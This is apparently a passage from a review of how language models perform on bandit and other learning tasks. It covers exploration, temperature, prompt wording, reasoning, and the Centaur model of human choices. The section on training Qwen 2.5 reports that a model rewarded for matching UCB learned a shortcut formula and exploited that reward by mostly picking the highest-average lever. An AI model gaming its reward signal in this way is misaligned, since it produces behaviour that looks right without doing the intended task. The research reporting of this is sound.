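Wang, Ward and Zhang had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between two planets that sometimes gave gold, with 200 runs of 100 trials in each condition. In the first condition, both planets gave gold 25% of the time. In an earlier study by other researchers, people split their choices 49% to 51% between two equally good options.

Averaged over all runs, the models split their choices fairly evenly between the planets. GPT-4.1 chose Planet X 55% of the time under one setting, and DeepSeek 50%. But individual runs were very uneven. With the most predictable setting for generating answers, DeepSeek chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 97% of its runs, Gemini 2.5 in 95% and GPT-4.1 in 90%. The models nearly always began with Planet X, the first one named in the prompt. After a trip without gold, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched planets only 3% of the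 time, and GPT-4.1 9% of the time.

Staying on one planet despite repeated failures did not reduce the models' rewards here, because both planets had the same chance of gold, and the models earned about the expected 25 rewards. But the models did not have this information in advance. For a player who starts with no information about the odds, three failures in a row on Planet X reduce its expected chance of gold to 1/5, while the chance for an untried Planet Y is still 1/2. A player who stays on X also neglects the planet it could learn the most about.

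In the second condition, X gave gold 75% of the time and Y 25%. With the same setting, the three models chose X on 95% to 98% of trials. These high rates could reflect a preference for X rather than learning, because X was the better planet in every run and the models already favored it on the first trial. A model that always answered "X" would score 100%. Randomly choosing which planet was better in each run would have separated the two explanations.

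Wang, Ward and Zhang also fitted the Rescorla-Wagner rule to the choices. They found low learning rates, between 0.09 and 0.33, and choices that followed the estimated values very strictly. They capped β, which measures this strictness, at 5, and nearly all the fits reached the cap. If one planet's value is 0.25 and the untried planet's is 0, the rule repeats the better choice only 78% of the time even at the cap, and the models repeated it far more often. The paper suggests adding a separate tendency to repeat earlier choices. This would probably describe the models better and might change the estimated learning rates.

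*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) found the same pattern when language-model agents chose which of two other agents to give a job to. Over 50 rounds, the agents in most runs ended up giving nearly all jobs to one of the two, and in many runs it was the worse one. The UCB algorithm tried both and then settled on the better one.

### Training on bandits

Researchers can also train a language model on a family of bandits, as they did with the 2016 networks. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), Chen, Chen and colleagues trained two versions of the open model Qwen 2.5, with 3 and 7 billion weights, on bandits with five levers. Every prompt contained a summary of pulls and average rewards. The researchers trained some models on worked examples of UCB calculations and others by reinforcement learning with one of three rewards: the lever's payout, a score based on regret, or 1 point for choosing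 the lever that UCB would choose.

The researchers trained the models on episodes of 50 pulls, then tested them on 64 episodes of 300 pulls. The table shows the results for the larger model. The last column gives the share of episodes in which the player never chose the best lever from pull 150 on.

| Player | Best lever chosen | Best lever abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 before training | 63.1% | 0.0% |
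| Trained on UCB examples | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded with the payout | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Rewarded by regret | 81.1% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| UCB | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Greedy algorithm | 71.7% | 25.0% |

Training made the model choose the best lever more often, but also made it abandon that lever in some episodes, which the untrained model never did. The model rewarded for matching UCB chose the best lever more often than UCB did, but abandoned it in six of 64 episodes, compared with three for UCB. The difference in abandonment alone is weak evidence that the model had become greedier than UCB.

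The model's written reasoning is better evidence. In 98% of its answers, it mentioned a formula that resembles UCB. For a lever with n pulls at pull t, the UCB bonus in this study is C√(ln t / n), while the model's version was C√(ln(n + 1) / n). With C = 0.5, a lever with two pulls has a UCB bonus of 0.54 at pull 10 and 0.84 at pull 300, so UCB eventually tries it again. In the model's version, the bonus stays at 0.37 until the lever is pulled again, so the model may never return to a lever that started badly.

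The researchers trace this to the reward. Late in an episode, UCB usually picks the lever with the highest average, so a model rewarded for matching UCB's choices can do well by always picking that lever. When the model departed even from its own formula, it chose the lever with the highest average more than 86% of the time.

The skills carried over to longer episodes and, to some extent, to other kinds of reward. Models trained on levers with continuous payouts could play win-or-nothing levers. But a model that had learned upper confidence bound (UCB) calculations from win-or-nothing examples made systematic arithmetic errors with negative rewards because it had never seen them in training.

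### Temperature and exploration

A language model writes its answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time. It scores every candidate for the next token, and the program turns the scores into probabilities and draws one candidate. The temperature τ controls how random this draw is. The probability of candidate v is proportional to e^(z_v/τ), where z_v is its score. If a model chooses lever A with a probability of 90% and lever B with 10% at a temperature of 1, these become 75% and 25% at a temperature of 2, and at 0 the model always chooses A.

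A higher temperature makes a model try other levers more often, regardless of how much information it has about each one. Binz and Schulz used a temperature of 0, as did Krishnamurthy and colleagues in many of their tests, so any exploration had to come from the model's own choices rather than from random sampling.

*DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) compared several temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B, with 500 pulls per run.

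| Player | Best lever chosen | Best lever abandoned | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, temperature 0 | 10.0% | 90% | 90.0 |
| Llama 3.1, temperature 1 | 13.1% | 85% | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.1, temperature 1.5 | 67.5% | 0% | 34.6 |
| Llama 3.1 with DORA | 70.3% | 0% | 28.7 |
| Greedy algorithm | 51.5% | 47% | 48.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 74.3% | 0% | 25.7 |
| UCB | 82.4% | 1% | 17.6 |

The results at temperature 0 match those of a model that pulls a single lever throughout each run, the best one in 2 of the 20 runs and a worse one in the other 18. At temperature 1.5, the model did much better, but it kept choosing poor levers until the end and gave more invalid answers.

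DORA, the researchers' aid to exploration, leaves the model's weights unchanged. In each round, the model proposes a list of possible actions. DORA scores each one by how probable the model finds its tokens, lowering the score if the probabilities vary widely within the answer. It then picks an action at random, with probability proportional to e^(λs), where s is the action's score. For the bandit, λ rises from 0 to 40 over the run. At 0, every action on the list is equally likely, and at 40, DORA nearly always picks the one with the highest score.

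DORA came close to Thompson sampling, but the gap between DORA and a temperature of 1.5 is smaller than the other rows suggest, and the comparison uses 20 runs for each set-up. The improvement is also little evidence of whether Llama can explore, because the researchers wrote the schedule that moves from exploring to exploiting, and the model only had to favour the better levers once it had evidence about them. In a different version, used for text adventures, the model decides at each step whether to explore.

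### Invalid answers

In a two-choice task, a language model can give an answer that is neither option, unlike a network with two outputs. Wang, Ward and Zhang limited answers to a single token and counted any answer other than "X" or "Y" as a trial without gold. At the highest temperature, Gemini 2.5 earned only 50 rewards in the condition with a better planet, as many as guessing would earn. Invalid answers, which they give as the reason, made up only about 2% of the total and can explain the loss of no more than about two rewards. The model also switched planets after 51% of its failures, so random choices caused most of the shortfall.

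Counting an invalid answer as a loss combines two abilities in one score, learning from rewards and following the required format. Experimenters can measure them separately by reporting the share of invalid answers and scoring only the valid ones.

### Wording

Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 on the same bandits with two different instructions. Both set the goal of maximising total reward, one by "pulling the arm" with the highest chance of success and the other by "finding out which arm" has it. Regret was much lower with the second instruction, and with the first the models often settled early on a poor arm. With the second instruction, GPT-4 performed about as well as the standard algorithms when the better of two arms had a chance of success at least 40 percentage points higher, but not when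 the gap was 20 points.

The models also searched a text version of the dark room, a grid of 5 by 5 squares. They often went back to squares they had already searched. Telling them to use the list of visited squares helped but did not solve the problem.

The names of the options can determine a model's score. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gave levers names that hinted at the best option or at a worse one. With three levers, Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.00 (0 is best) with helpful names and 0.79 with misleading ones. The figures were 0.04 and 0.79 for OLMo-3.1-32B, and 0.13 and 0.27 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. With helpful names, Qwen tried one lever and stayed with it, so its perfect score involved no learning. Gemini tried nearly all the levers whatever their names, which explains why the names affected it less.

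The position of the good option can have the same effect. In *TextBandit* (2025), Lim, Damerla and colleagues told models the results of their choices only in words, such as "You earned a token". Qwen3-4B chose the better of two slot machines 89.2% of the time, and three other small models did so between 25% and 38% of the time. But the better machine was always number 2, so a model that preferred to answer "2" would have done well without learning. The scores of the comparison algorithms are also hard to interpret. Random choice scored 31.8%, although guessing between two machines is right half the time. That score is close to the average for guessing among two, three, four and five machines, which suggests that the algorithms' scores include versions of the task with more than two machines.

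### Recognising a textbook task

A language model may recognise the task it is playing. Chen, Chen and colleagues' prompt opens with "In a 5-armed bandit problem". Early in its training, the model rewarded for matching UCB wrote out the correct UCB formula, though it made arithmetic mistakes. This model had been given no worked examples, so the formula must have come from its general training on text. Krishnamurthy and colleagues included the advertising scenario partly because bandit algorithms are often used to recommend content, so the scenario might prompt the model to use what it knows about them.

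A language model that plays a bandit task by applying a known formula learns only each lever's average reward within the episode. Its success is therefore weak evidence about learning from experience, though this doesn't matter to someone who only wants a model to play bandits well. Disguising the levers as planets or slot machines hides the name of the task but not its structure.

A better test would use a bandit on which the textbook strategy does badly, such as the 2016 task with an informative eleventh lever. A language model given the rule for that lever in its prompt could reason its way to the answer. If the prompt instead contained only records of several earlier episodes, the model would have to discover the rule, and good first and second choices in a new episode would show that it had.

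### Reasoning before choosing

Many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) tested separately how this affects collecting evidence in a bandit task and drawing a conclusion from it.

A player chooses among four buttons that each show red or green when pressed. One shows red 90% of the time and the other three 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the biased button, and only this answer counts. In some rounds, up to three buttons are out of use. One red result from a button raises the probability that it is the biased one from 25% to 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 37.5%, and one green result lowers it to 6.25%.

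Since the ideal strategy is known, the researchers could divide a player's shortfall into two parts. They first calculated how often an ideal judge, given the evidence the player collected, would have named the right button. The gap between this figure and the player's score measures the loss from poor conclusions, and the gap between it and the ideal player's score measures the loss from poor choices of what to press.

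The ideal player finds the biased button in 67.8% of games. The human volunteers, most of whom played 100 games, found it in about 61%, as did the best model, GPT-5 mini. In the eight models tested with both little and extended reasoning, the extra reasoning reduced the loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor presses by only 3.0. With extended reasoning, some models drew conclusions at least as well as people. Every model chose its presses less well than people did, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one.

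Without extended reasoning, GPT-5's button presses were almost unrelated to the evidence, and after 15 presses the button it named had on average a 52% chance of being correct. With extended reasoning, that average rose to 80%.

Some models depend less on reasoning. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used a different kind of decision task with uncertain outcomes. At one level of difficulty, reasoning reduced GPT-5.5's regret from 0.029 to 0.005, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's only from 0.007 to 0.005.

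Stronger models have since replaced all the language models in this section. These older models' failures on bandits are evidence about particular models and prompts, and the best current models may not share them. The finding that models have trouble with exploration, or choosing what to try, may hold for longer than the scores, because this weakness appeared in models as different as GPT-4 and GPT-5 mini.

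### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

Researchers also use these tasks to train language models to predict what people will choose. The best-known of these models is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They took the version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, including bandits and the two-step task. The data include 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people. The training raised the probability that the model gave to each person's actual next choice.

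Predicting people's choices is different from learning to learn. If a person never changes levers after a loss, an accurate model predicts that the person will stay with the same lever, and a model that predicted the best lever instead would score worse. Centaur can therefore predict human choices very well without choosing well itself in bandit tasks.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested the language model Centaur by letting it make its own choices instead of predicting people's. One lever gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped after 50 trials. Centaur's shift away from the previously better lever was weak and varied widely between runs, and some runs showed no shift. The study compared Centaur with a simple model that tends to repeat the last choice. This model predicts people fairly well because they mostly repeat their choices too,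 but when it makes its own choices, it ignores rewards and cannot adapt to a reversal.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects to calling Centaur a model of cognition because Centaur provides no mechanism for how people choose, and the same method could fit data that have nothing to do with human thought. The study instead calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a similar criticism using the two-step task. It argues that reproducing people's choices does not show that Centaur has the three things an agent needs to perform the task: a way to learn gradually from rewards, a way to evaluate first choices using the transition odds, and a memory that lasts from the first choice to the outcome. The second requirement is debatable, though, because the latent-state strategy passes the task with a fixed rule instead.

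A third criticism is that such models might use shortcuts. Two 2025 studies, one by Xie and Zhu and one by Liu and Ding, reported that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when the researchers reduced the prompt to a person's past choices or removed the instructions. The model might therefore mostly be continuing a pattern of button presses. Each study covered only four experiments.

Oh and Gobet (2026) replied with a broader test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the prompt step by step in 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance. They did worse than chance when vague phrases such as "some points" replaced the stimuli and outcomes, and worse still when given only past choices. The models needed to know what the person had seen and won. Part of the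 drop could also come from the format of the vague prompts, which the models had never seen in training. An unfamiliar format can mislead a model that would otherwise only be uncertain.

Model size made little difference to these predictions. Extra training raised the average probability that a model with 0.6 billion weights gave to people's actual choices from about 48% to about 59%. The researchers' reproduction of Centaur, with over 100 times as many weights, also reached about 59%. On 18 experiments from a newer collection, Psych-201, however, larger models did better, and the averages of eight models ranged from 36% to 45%. The models are thus reliable mainly for kinds of experiment they have already seen.

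Oh and Gobet accept that the models explain nothing about how people make choices. They recommend using the models to estimate how predictable people's behaviour is, so that researchers can see how much a theory could improve. Ger and colleagues used recurrent networks for the same purpose on the two-step task.

### Language models as theorists and task writers

Language models can also help explain people's choices. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) had Qwen 2.5 write small programs that predict these choices, keep the best ones, and improve on them. Their data include choices from 548 people who each did 200 trials of the original two-step task. An automatic check rejected any program that used the choice it was supposed to predict or anything that happened later.

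The researchers scored each program with a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower scores are better. The usual mixture of model-free and model-based learning scored 255 on people left out of the search, and the best kinds of new program averaged 221. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead used patterns of activity inside language models to suggest improvements to the standard models of the two-step task. The participants in both studies are people, and neither study tests whether a language model gets better at learning.

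Language models can also write the problems used to train a conventional meta-learner. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, had a language model write about 10,000 problems in which a learner must work out how one quantity depends on another, such as a person's weight on the calories they eat. About 75% of the relationships were straight lines, and most of these sloped upwards. The researchers also had a language model write problems about sorting things into categories. They then trained networks on the problems, and the networks learned new ones without changing their weights.

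Like people, the networks learned rising lines more easily than falling ones and had the most difficulty with repeating, wave-like relationships. Across 15 experiments, they also predicted people's answers better than several established models. As in 2016, slow learning took place on one family of problems, but here the language model made that family resemble the problems people meet in everyday life.
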